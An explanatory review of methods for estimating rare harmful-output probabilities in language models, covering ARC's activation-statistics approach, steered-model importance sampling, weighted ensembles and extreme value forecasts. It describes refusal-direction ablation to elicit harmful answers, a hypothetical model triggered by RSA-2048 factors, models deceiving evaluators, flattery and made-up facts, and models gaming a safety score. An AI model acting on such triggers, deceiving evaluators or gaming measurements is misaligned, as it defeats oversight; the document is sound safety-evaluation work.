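ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a simple way to estimate failure probability from activation statistics. It treats the model and the judge as one large network that outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The evaluator starts with a distribution over inputs, such as a Gaussian, and uses the weights to calculate the mean and covariance of the first layer's activations. The evaluator then approximates those activations as a Gaussian with that mean and covariance, uses it to calculate the mean and covariance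 for the second layer, and repeats the process through the remaining layers. The final distribution gives the estimated probability of a failure without the evaluator having to run the network on any actual prompts.

Using a model's structure could make tiny probabilities easy to calculate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a judge that reports a catastrophe if and only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a reported catastrophe is 10^-18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate this, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

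The 10^-18 estimate in this example depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the upper limit is 10^-6, because all three can't hold together more often than any one of them does. If they always occurred together, the probability would be exactly 10^-6. To establish 10^-18 as an upper limit, an evaluator would have to prove something about how the conditions can depend on each other.

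ARC considers the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. First, it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but if the function is too complicated to analyse, the method treats them as independent coin flips and estimates that they agree half the time.

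The other flaw concerns activations that no input produces. If the fitted distribution includes them, a network that checks its own activations for consistency will appear to fail checks it always passes. If the distribution excludes them, every estimate is the exact failure rate on some set of inputs, so it can be above zero only if a failing input exists. Suppose a function is equally likely to output 0 on all N inputs or to output 1 on just one of them, and nobody can tell which. A sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1 is 1/(2N). A distribution limited to possible activations would usually have to give zero, because finding an input where the function outputs 1 is too hard. ARC therefore expects that good estimates will not correspond to any distribution over activations.

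ARC's newer goal is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has a short explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling. In no more time than n runs of the network take, the algorithm must achieve an average squared error no larger than that of n random samples. It must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it means the estimate can't depend on assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

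Matching the accuracy of sampling isn't enough for rare failures. If the true failure probability is p, an estimate from n samples has an average squared error of about p/n. An algorithm that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/n, so it would meet the accuracy condition for exactly the failures that n samples are likely to miss. ARC expects that an algorithm that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The programme's usefulness for rare failures depends on this expectation.

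The clearest results so far are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wilson Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (simple networks without the attention steps that transformers use) with Gaussian inputs. Their method calculates each layer's cumulants, which include means, variances and more complex statistics, from those of the layer before. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can outperform sampling, including for rare events in which the output crosses a threshold.

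In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer describes the method's error as an average over random weights. The method could therefore be much less accurate for a particular network, and trained weights are far from random. According to ARC's tail-risk paper, treating a trained model as a random one would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe. ARC plans to monitor training, record structure as it forms, and use it in the estimate. Winer says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step.

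### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that this kind of estimation will become useful. ARC recommends his criticisms to readers interested in objections to its programme, although Winer notes that the criticisms predate much of the current work.

In one of Matolcsi's examples, a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives a failure probability of 8 in a trillion. But unkind prompts may also tend to be untrue, and an analysis of the model's weights might not reveal that correlation, because it comes from the people who write the prompts. If none of the 10,000 prompts had all three properties, the zero-failure bound would be 3 in 10,000, about 40 million times as high as the estimate, and the sample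 wouldn't show where the true value lies between the two.

Matolcsi reports ARC's answer that an estimate only has to reflect what the model has learned. If the model has learned the correlation, the analysis should find it in the weights, and otherwise the estimate can leave it out. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for a model that is planning to cause harm, but of little help with ordinary misbehaviour, because a model has no reason to learn how often users will accidentally trigger it.

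Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples and using deductive analysis only for the model. Training might have shaped the model to deceive its evaluators, but nature has not shaped the inputs to do so. This answers the worry about deception, but it doesn't provide the missing data. The evaluator still has to assume a shape for the input distribution, much as GA-AMLS needs a prior, because 10,000 prompts provide almost no evidence about how three such rare properties combine. Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

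Matolcsi also returns to Christiano's model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. An evaluator could include random pairs of numbers of the right length in the test distribution, but the chance of drawing the right pair would be less than one in 10^600. An estimate that low could be accurate for the test distribution, and the model would still fail as soon as someone published the factors. Training the model to lower the estimate wouldn't help either, because a number that small would be indistinguishable from noise.

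ARC accepts that its current methods can't handle this case. It hopes to build into the estimate all the information the model has about its future inputs, including that someone may eventually factor the number. A record of training might well show that a model has learned to check for the factors. Turning that into a failure probability would also require a forecast of when the factors will become public, and the model may have no better information about this than anyone else.

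Matolcsi thinks the most serious objection is that the estimation problem itself may be too hard. His example is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, will write at least 100 words that end in "I want to kill you". So many different texts could lead to that ending that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model as the judge, which would reduce the failure to a single token, but the calculation would still have to cover all the text that leads up to it.

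ARC agrees that accurate estimates are impossible to compute efficiently in general, and illustrates this with logical formulas. Such a formula is typically a list of conditions, and a random assignment of true and false values meets each condition with probability 7/8. For 100 conditions, multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 1.6 in a million that a random assignment meets them all. This is the correct average over randomly chosen formulas, but the true value for a particular formula may be zero or far higher. The average is a poor guide if someone selected the formula for a purpose.

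ARC replies that estimates don't have to be precise to be useful. A model that deliberately causes harm should do it far more often than one that could only cause harm by accident, so a rough estimate might be enough to tell them apart. ARC also hopes to match whatever the model, or the process that trained it, "knows" about the probability of failure. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still can't explain what this second goal means. He argues that if it refers to a probability the model uses in its own planning, the task is to get the model to reveal a belief, which is a different unsolved problem.

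Telling two kinds of model apart may be more realistic than measuring a failure rate, but it wouldn't give a regulator a number. Matolcsi sees more promise in training a model to lower the estimate, without treating the estimate as a real probability. He thinks even much simpler tools than ARC's could be useful for this.

### Which of these results are bounds?

QLD, GA-AMLS and ARC's deductions each produce an estimate that would be correct under some assumption about independence, the prior or the model's structure. None of them gives a limit on how wrong that assumption could be, so any of them could produce an estimate of one in a billion when the true probability is much higher.

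QLD does find the design point as an intermediate step, so an evaluator who knew the exact mean and covariance could apply the upper limit on failure probability for convex failure regions, 1/(1 + β²). But this limit is weak, because β would have to exceed about 148 to improve on the zero-failure bound from the same 65,536 samples, which is about 4.6 in 100,000.

ITGIS gives a lower bound on the failure probability p. Its unadjusted estimates are never negative and average p over repeated runs, so they exceed 20p at most 5% of the time. One-twentieth of an unadjusted estimate is therefore a lower bound on p with 95% confidence. There is no matching upper bound, because the search can return zero even when p is well above zero.

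The tightest upper limits in the benchmark come from the reference sample. If a token ranked first four times in 4.3 billion prompts, its probability is at most about 2.1 in a billion, with 95% confidence. If it never ranked first, the limit is about 0.7 in a billion. These limits need no assumption about activations, but the sample requires 65,536 times as many model calls as the methods it was meant to check.

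## Can a steered model be used to estimate how often the original fails?

A model assigns probabilities to texts but not to activations, which is why evaluators need an activation prior. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of any answer to a given prompt. An evaluator can therefore generate failing answers with a perturbed model, then weight each one using its probability under the unperturbed model.

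### Reweighting the answers

Take a single prompt, and let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the answer y. The failure probability for this prompt, q, is the sum of P(y) over all the answers that the judge would flag. Now steer the model, and let S(y) be the probability that the steered model gives the answer y. Multiplying and dividing by S(y) changes nothing, so

q = Σ P(y) = Σ S(y) × P(y)/S(y), summed over flagged answers

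The last expression is an average over the steered model's answers, in which each flagged answer counts as its weight, w(y) = P(y)/S(y), and every other answer counts as zero. The evaluator can estimate this average by drawing n answers from the steered model, adding up the weights of the flagged ones, and dividing by n. This is importance sampling, with the steered model as the proposal model.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the steered model gives it once in five. The answer's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered model, which is 0.00001/0.2, or 0.00005. If the answer appears 100 times in 500 steered answers, the estimate is 100 × 0.00005/500, or one in 100,000. On average, the estimate equals the original model's failure rate, as long as the steered model can produce every failing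 answer that the original can.

To find P(y), the evaluator runs the unperturbed model on the prompt followed by the answer and multiplies the probabilities it gives to each answer token. No perturbed activation enters this calculation, so it doesn't matter whether any prompt could produce the activations that steering creates. If steering pushes the model into a state it would never reach by itself, the resulting answers are usually ones the original model would almost never give, so their weights are tiny. A model that fails on nearly every request under steering can therefore still get a very low estimated failure rate.

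The estimate applies only to the chosen prompt. In Christiano's example, a model misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. Steering might bring out the bad behaviour on an ordinary prompt, but the unperturbed model would give those answers almost no probability, so the estimate would be close to zero. This would be correct for the ordinary prompt, but it would not measure how likely the model is to misbehave on a prompt that contains the factors.

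### How Angell and colleagues chose a steered model

Importance sampling works with any proposal model in principle, but a bad one can make it useless in practice. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences build up. If the steered model makes each token of a 200-token answer 5% more likely than the original does, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely.

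Angell and colleagues started from the direction in activation space that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They averaged a model's activations over 128 requests of each kind, took the difference as a "refusal direction", and used 32 more of each to choose the best layer and token position. They then removed part of every activation's component along this direction. With h as the activation and r as a refusal direction of length one, the steered activation is

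h - λ(r · h)r

The steering strength λ runs from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which removes the component completely. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but they are less like the ones that the original model would give. The researchers used two further settings to keep the models close:

- Mixing: at each token, the program averages the steered and original models' probabilities, in a fixed proportion.
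- Switching back: after a set number of tokens, the original model writes the rest of the answer. The later tokens then have the same probability under both models and cancel out of the weight.

An ideal proposal model would give only failing answers, in the same proportions as the original model gives them. Every weight would then equal q, and one sample would be enough. Nobody can build this model without already knowing q, so Angell and colleagues looked for the settings that came closest to it. They generated answers with randomly chosen settings and picked the combination that maximised

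Σ w(y) ln S(y), summed over the flagged answers

This is the cross-entropy method, which favours settings that make the flagged answers likely, especially those that the original model is most likely to give. The paper chose the settings using 10% of the queries and then used them for all of the queries. In its tests, these settings gave a lower error than the fixed steering strengths it compared them with. However, a failure that never appears in the trial answers has no influence on the choice of settings.

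### Results on 313 harmful requests

The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from the original, unsteered models.

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues then estimated each request's failure probability from 1,000 steered answers, and the estimates mostly agreed with the failure rates among the 10,000 ordinary answers. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With 500 ordinary samples, an evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure that rare.

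They also tested two kinds of misbehaviour on harmless questions, flattering the user and making up facts, using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

These comparisons can't validate the smallest estimates. The lowest nonzero failure rate measurable from 10,000 answers is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests whose ordinary answers contained no failures, leaving only about 85 of the 313 requests for Phi-4. They also raised any estimate below one in a million to that value before comparing. Excluding the requests with no failures also biases the reference rates upward. A request with a true failure probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 answers, and if it does, its reference rate is at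 least ten times too high.

Yet some of the estimates are far smaller than this. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10^-12, or one harmful answer in 200 billion. For Qwen2.5-7B it is zero. These estimates may be right, but the experiment doesn't test them.

### A failure that steering hides

A proposal model can make one kind of failure common while making another rarer. For example, steering against refusal should produce more answers that comply with a harmful request, but it might also produce fewer answers that refuse yet reveal a dangerous detail while explaining why.

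Suppose the original model has both failures on some prompt, with these invented probabilities:

| | Original model | Steered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.00005 |
| Refuses but gives away a detail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 100 |

With 500 steered answers, the evaluator sees about 100 failures of the first kind and estimates the failure probability as one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 9%. There is a 99.95% chance that the sample contains no failures of the second kind. The true failure probability is 11 in 100,000, eleven times the estimate, and the evaluator cannot detect this error from the sample.

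The second failure appears in one run out of 2,000. Its weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 20%, nearly 2,000 times too high. The estimates are right on average only because these rare, enormous overestimates offset underestimates in other runs. By contrast, 30,000 answers from the original model would include the second failure 95% of the time.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a share r of the steered model's answers fail, the variance of the estimate is

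(q²/n) × [(1 - r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term is large when failures are still rare under steering. In the second, χ² measures how far the steered model's mix of failures differs from the original's. In the example, the first term is 4 and the second is about 826,000, so the real standard error is about 41 times the true probability. An evaluator who has seen only the first failure would calculate the second term as zero, because all the observed weights are the same.

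The effective sample size is a common check on importance sampling, and it falls when a few weights dominate. It would be perfect here for the same reason. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high no matter how poorly the proposal model covers failures outside the sample, and they use it only for tuning.

### What the sample can guarantee

Importance sampling does give a lower limit on the failure probability q. By Markov's inequality, q is at least one-twentieth of the estimate with 95% confidence, as with the unadjusted estimates of ITGIS. In the example, this limit is one in two million.

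An evaluator can get a tighter limit by splitting the sample in advance. If five independent batches each give an estimate, the chance that all five exceed cq is at most 1/c⁵. This is 5% when c is about 1.82, so the smallest of the five estimates divided by 1.82 is also a 95% lower limit. With 100 answers in each batch, this limit would typically be about four in a million in the example, less than a factor of three below the estimate. The limit is valid even though the sample missed most of the failure probability, because missed failures can only raise the true value.

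An upper limit has to allow for those missed failures. One way is to take some of the answers from the original model. Suppose that before each answer, the program chooses the original model with probability α and the steered model otherwise. A missed failure of probability m then has at least an αm chance of appearing in each answer, whatever steering does to it. If it never appears in n answers, the 95% upper limit on its probability is

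m ≈ 3/(αn)

This is the zero-failure bound for the αn answers that came from the original model. With 1,000 answers and α at one half, the limit is 0.6%, compared with 0.3% if all had come from the original model. Mixing also stops any weight from exceeding 1/α, which prevents the enormous overestimates. The evaluator can then use standard formulas for an upper limit on q itself, but those also contain a term proportional to 1/(αn).

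Angell and colleagues mix at every token, which gives a much weaker guarantee. If each token gets at least a share α of its original probability, an answer of T tokens is guaranteed only a share α^T. Even with α at 0.9, this is about 0.003% for 100 tokens, and the upper limit from 1,000 answers would be above 100%. Switching back early helps, because only the tokens before the switch reduce the guaranteed share. With α at one half and a switch after five tokens, that share is 1/32, and 1,000 answers give a limit of 9.6%.

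Choosing a different proposal model would not avoid this problem. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 under both models, so steering can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely. If any answer could be a failure, the worst case is a failure among the answers that steering made less likely, and ordinary sampling is better for those. Steering can improve on the 3/n limit only if the evaluator has grounds for ruling out such failures.

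### How many samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis, in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), showed that importance sampling needs about e^D samples. Here D is the average of

ln(P(y | failure)/S(y))

over the answers that the original model gives when it fails. P(y | failure) is the share of the original model's failures that take the form y. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

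*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives the theorem in more detail. With e^(D+t) samples, the average relative error is at most e^(-t/4) plus a second term, which is small if the logarithm rarely exceeds D by more than t/2. If the logarithm is also rarely far below D, an estimate from e^(D-t) samples is very unlikely to be close to the true value. Even reducing e^(-t/4) to 8% requires t = 10, or about 22,000 times e^D samples.

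If compliance were the only failure in the example, e^D would be 5. Including the second failure raises it to about 240,000. For ordinary sampling, the same formula gives 1/q, or about 9,000, so steering requires about 27 times as many samples. But an evaluator can calculate D only from known failures. After seeing 100 compliant answers, they would conclude that five samples were enough.

### Tests against known probabilities

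Importance sampling can be accurate for very rare failures if the evaluator knows exactly what they look like. Yang and colleagues tested this with failures whose probabilities they could measure independently. In their main test, a failure meant that a chosen token appeared in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. For each answer, they added up the probabilities the model gave that token at each step, stopping if it appeared. Because this method didn't require the token to appear, about a million answers were enough to measure a probability of four in a billion to within 1%.

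Their method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the model's weights instead of its activations. It trains a copy of the model to make the target token more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. This takes 38,400 training answers. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it doesn't need examples of the failure, which can be hard to get when failures are very rare.

For 60 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 answers from the trained copy of GPT-2 Small were typically enough to estimate the probability within a factor of 15 in 95% of runs. For 50-token answers and probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, getting within a factor of ten that reliably took about 1,100 answers, compared with 92 million from ordinary sampling. Including training reduced this advantage, but it was still more than 800-fold.

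Yang and colleagues trained a steered version that adds one vector to the activations at every layer. It did less well, losing more of its advantage as the accuracy requirement tightened. A single vector may be too simple to make a failure common while preserving the relative frequencies of its different forms.

More complicated failures were also harder for Iterative Unalignment. When three tokens had to appear in a set order, it needed up to 2,090 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and up to 35 times less computation once training was included. When the tokens could appear in any order, it needed at most 196 times fewer samples and 11 times less computation.

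One of their smaller tests reproduces the missed-failure problem. They trained a proposal model to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability of failure under a definition that also included other words. The error grew as they added more words to the definition. An evaluator of a real model faces a similar problem, because the training signal covers only the failures somebody thought of.

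Average squared error can hide this problem when researchers compare methods. If error is measured as a fraction of the true value, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a squared error of 81. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the token with the worst estimates, almost all of them too low, appeared to show the greatest improvement over ordinary sampling. They therefore score methods by how many factors of ten separate the estimate from the true value.

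### Sampling only from the original model

Another approach selects which of the model's partial answers to continue, without altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists use to simulate proteins.

Suppose the program starts 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few tokens it sorts them into two groups: 990 that look ordinary and 10 that seem to be heading towards a failure. It then gives each group 500 places. It keeps about half of the ordinary answers, roughly doubling their weights, and makes about 50 copies of each of the other 10, dividing each answer's weight among its copies. The original model continues all 1,000, and the copies diverge because each token is a random draw. The program repeats the sorting and copying several times, then adds up the weights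 of the finished answers that the judge flags.

On average, the estimate equals the true failure probability, however the program forms the groups. Good groups only make the estimate less variable. Early in an answer, Liu and colleagues group by the model's internal activations, which can show signs of a failure before the text does. Later, they group by the judge's score.

Their first test used a small story-writing model and a prompt for which about one story in 80,000 was toxic. With 14,336 stories per run, the best grouping estimated this rate as well as about twice as many ordinary samples would. Using the judge's score throughout was only as good as 0.38 times as many ordinary samples, and random grouping was only as good as 0.18 times as many, so poor grouping did worse than ordinary sampling. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability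 being estimated.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. Its estimates varied more between runs than those from ordinary sampling would have, and by the same formula it was equivalent to ordinary sampling with about 0.6 times as many samples. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble was again more accurate, with average errors of 14% to 26% in three categories, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The comparison may be unfair to steering. A proposal model should fail more often than the original, but on the disinformation request the steered model gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time and the original 2.6%. Failures that common are also easy to measure by ordinary sampling.

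In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues set up both methods to estimate how often a story had a toxicity score of at least 5. They then widened the definition of failure by lowering that threshold, and reused the same samples. The table gives failures per 100,000 stories.

| Score that counts as a failure | Ordinary sampling | Steered model | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
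| 4.5 or more | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 4 or more | 12.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 or more | 28.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

The steered model was accurate for the failures it was tuned to produce but missed more than half of the wider set. Weighted Ensemble stayed accurate because its answers still came from the original model. It still has some of the same trade-off, because in the example with 1,000 answers, 500 rather than 990 continue from ordinary-looking beginnings. A failure that gives no early sign has about half as many chances to appear, so the upper limit on its probability roughly doubles.

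*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also uses the original model to write the text. The program cuts a finished answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to a score. Repeating this many times, with a gradually stronger preference for extreme scores, produces answers in the tail of the score distribution. A statistical correction then removes the effect of the preference. The basic method needs only the model's text, so it could work through an ordinary commercial interface.

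The researchers tested the method on a model trained on children's stories, and treated text that was very hard to read as the failure. The method generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples would contain, and reached difficulty scores that ordinary sampling never produced. Some of the hardest stories were mostly the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, a failure that few people would have thought to look for. Estimates far into the tail still changed substantially when the researchers doubled the number of steps, though the researchers judged the order of magnitude to be about right.

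Readability changes gradually, so the method can measure whether it is getting closer to a failure. It works less well when failures are isolated. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their token tests, with settings they didn't tune for each token, it estimated a probability of six in 10,000 almost exactly. For three tokens with probabilities below two in a million, it found no examples and returned zero. They note that such runs can still pass the standard checks for convergence.

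### Extrapolating from a model without refusals

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use a perturbed model but don't reweight its answers. They blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed, in varying proportions. As the original's share rose, the logarithm of the harmful-answer rate fell roughly in a straight line. They fitted this line where the rate was below 50% but still measurable, then extended it to estimate the original model's rate.

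Pernice and Aranguri showed the thirtyfold reduction in sampling for sorting prompts, not for measuring rates. From 200 harmful requests, they selected those that drew no harmful answer in 100 tries, then tried to identify which of these would draw at least one in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. This doesn't show that the method estimates rates accurately, because a method could separate the groups perfectly and still put every probability ten times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version of importance sampling they tested used the copy without refusals directly, with none of the tuning, mixing or switching back that Angell and colleagues recommend.

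Without reweighting, the estimates don't average out to the true probability, so they don't even give a lower limit. The extrapolation relies on the line staying straight, and a second kind of failure could bend it between the measured blends and the original model. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 10% when the original's share of the blend is 50%, and 1% when it is 70%. The line then predicts about 0.03% for the original model. If the model also has a failure unrelated to refusal, at a rate of 0.1% in every blend, the true rate is about four times the prediction. At a share of 70%, the second failure would raise the measured rate only from 1% to 1.1%, which is too small a difference to detect with the 100 or fewer answers used at each point.

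## Do estimates on test prompts carry over to deployment?

An importance sampling estimate applies to one exact prompt, but users can ask for the same thing in many ways. To see how much the wording matters, Angell and colleagues used another language model, Grok-3, to write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings and weren't designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers then used their steered-model method to estimate how often each paraphrase would lead to a harmful answer.

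The table compares the original wording of two requests with the most harmful of the 25 paraphrases.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10^-7 | 0.28 |
| | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10^-7 | 0.19 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 0.45 |
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10^-7 | 0.0014 |
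| | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10^-12 | 0.0015 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, changing "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes" to "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances" raised the estimate by a factor of about two million. The table shows the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording changes the estimate less. The smallest estimates are doubtful because sampling from a steered model can miss failures. But the large estimates are easy to check, and ordinary sampling on the most harmful paraphrases gave similar results.

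If users chose equally often among the original wording and its 25 paraphrases, the one paraphrase with a failure probability of 0.28 would alone make the average failure probability at least 1.1%, about 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. An evaluator who tested only the original wording would learn almost nothing about this average, however precise the estimate.

### Forecasting the worst query

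If a few queries account for most of the risk, an evaluator needs to know how the failure probabilities of the worst queries rise as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues forecast this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. They measure the failure probability q(x) of each test query x, then forecast Q(n), the value that only one query in n exceeds. In a deployment of n queries, the worst query should have a failure probability of roughly Q(n).

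The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = -ln(-ln q(x))

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that ln S(ψ) is a straight line for high scores, fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extends it to a share of 1/n. In terms of the original probabilities, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

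| Number of queries, n | Q(n) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as a test set, and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, in most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence.

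The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although 72% were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The failure probability p is an average over all queries, so it differs from the worst query's risk. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one answer. This is more closely related to p, because for independent queries it equals 1 - (1 - p)^n. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of 20 (1.3 orders of magnitude) on average. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by a factor of about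 1.5 on average, but the failures were much more common.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses how such forecasts go wrong. Some error is noise from the choice of test queries, and further error arises if the true tail curves away from the fitted line. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of query that is missing from the test, because the ten highest scores then come only from the other kinds.

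One test of the method used real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An answer counted as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only eight times as large as the test set.

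Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast fits it. On the WildChat prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model. However, the training needs samples of the queries the model will receive in deployment, and the model may learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer.

### Testing on new wordings

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their paraphrases. If F(τ) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds τ is

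1 - F(τ)^n

They estimated F(τ) from a test set containing a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and treated the other 70% as deployment. The predictions were close to the results at a range of thresholds.

Both sets came from the same distribution, so the experiment tests only sampling error. The sets were also more alike than two samples of user queries would be, because the test set almost certainly contained some version of every request. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the chance that all 25 were assigned to the deployment set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The experiment shows that estimates from some of Grok-3's wordings carry over to its other wordings of the same 309 requests. Holding out all the paraphrases of some requests would have been a harder test.

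### How much a change in inputs can matter

Let T(x) be the probability of input x in testing and D(x) its probability in deployment. Suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in deployment as in testing, so that D(x)/T(x) is never above M. The failure probability in deployment is then

p_D = Σ D(x)q(x) = Σ T(x) × D(x)/T(x) × q(x) ≤ M × Σ T(x)q(x) = M × p_T

where p_T is the failure probability in testing. So the failure probability can grow at most M-fold. If M is a million, a failure probability of 10^-9 in testing could become 10^-3 in deployment. At a billion queries a day, that is the difference between one failure a day and a million.

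The increase is this large only if the inputs that cause failures become a million times more common. This could happen if a model fails only on questions about an event that occurs after evaluators collect their test prompts.

The bound also applies to the zero-failure limit, which becomes 3M/n after n trials without a failure. An evaluator who can justify an M of 10 needs ten times as many trials for the same limit. But M is hard to keep small when inputs are long. If each token of a 500-token prompt is 2% more likely in deployment, the whole prompt is about 20,000 times more likely. Most such differences in style won't affect safety, so the bound is often far too pessimistic.

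Comparing broad categories of input gives a much smaller M. For example, medical questions might be three times as common in deployment as in testing. But the bound then holds only if the model fails equally often on medical questions in testing and in deployment, and the paraphrase experiment shows how much the failure rate can vary between phrasings of a single request. Matching the frequency of each property separately isn't enough either. Matolcsi pointed out that the people who write the prompts determine which properties occur together.

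For an input that testing can never produce, T(x) is zero and no finite M exists. Even a tiny share of such inputs can greatly increase the failure probability. Suppose deployment is identical to testing except that one query in a million comes from a new source, and the model fails on all of those. The failure probability rises from 10^-9 to about 10^-6, but a sample of 10,000 deployment queries would have a 99% chance of containing nothing from the new source. Schwarzer and Niekum similarly prove that, however close two distributions are by two standard measures, their worst-query risks can be arbitrarily far apart if the deployment is large enough.

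An attacker also makes M unbounded, by choosing inputs because they cause failures. Someone who finds a prompt with a failure probability of 0.28 can send it thousands of times, even if ordinary users would never write it. Each query then has a 0.28 chance of failure, whatever the average was in testing. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it. They suggest building test sets from past usage or a small beta test, but note that this doesn't account for changes over time.

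### Errors by the judge

Suppose a judge misses a share m of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe outputs. The measured failure rate is then

(1 - m)p + f(1 - p)

If the true failure probability p is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, ten million outputs will contain about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. The measured rate will be about 100 times too high. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't give a reliable estimate, because that number has a standard deviation of about 32, three times the number of real failures.

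False alarms also distort extreme value forecasts, since the ten highest-scoring queries may be the ones whose answers the judge most often misreads.

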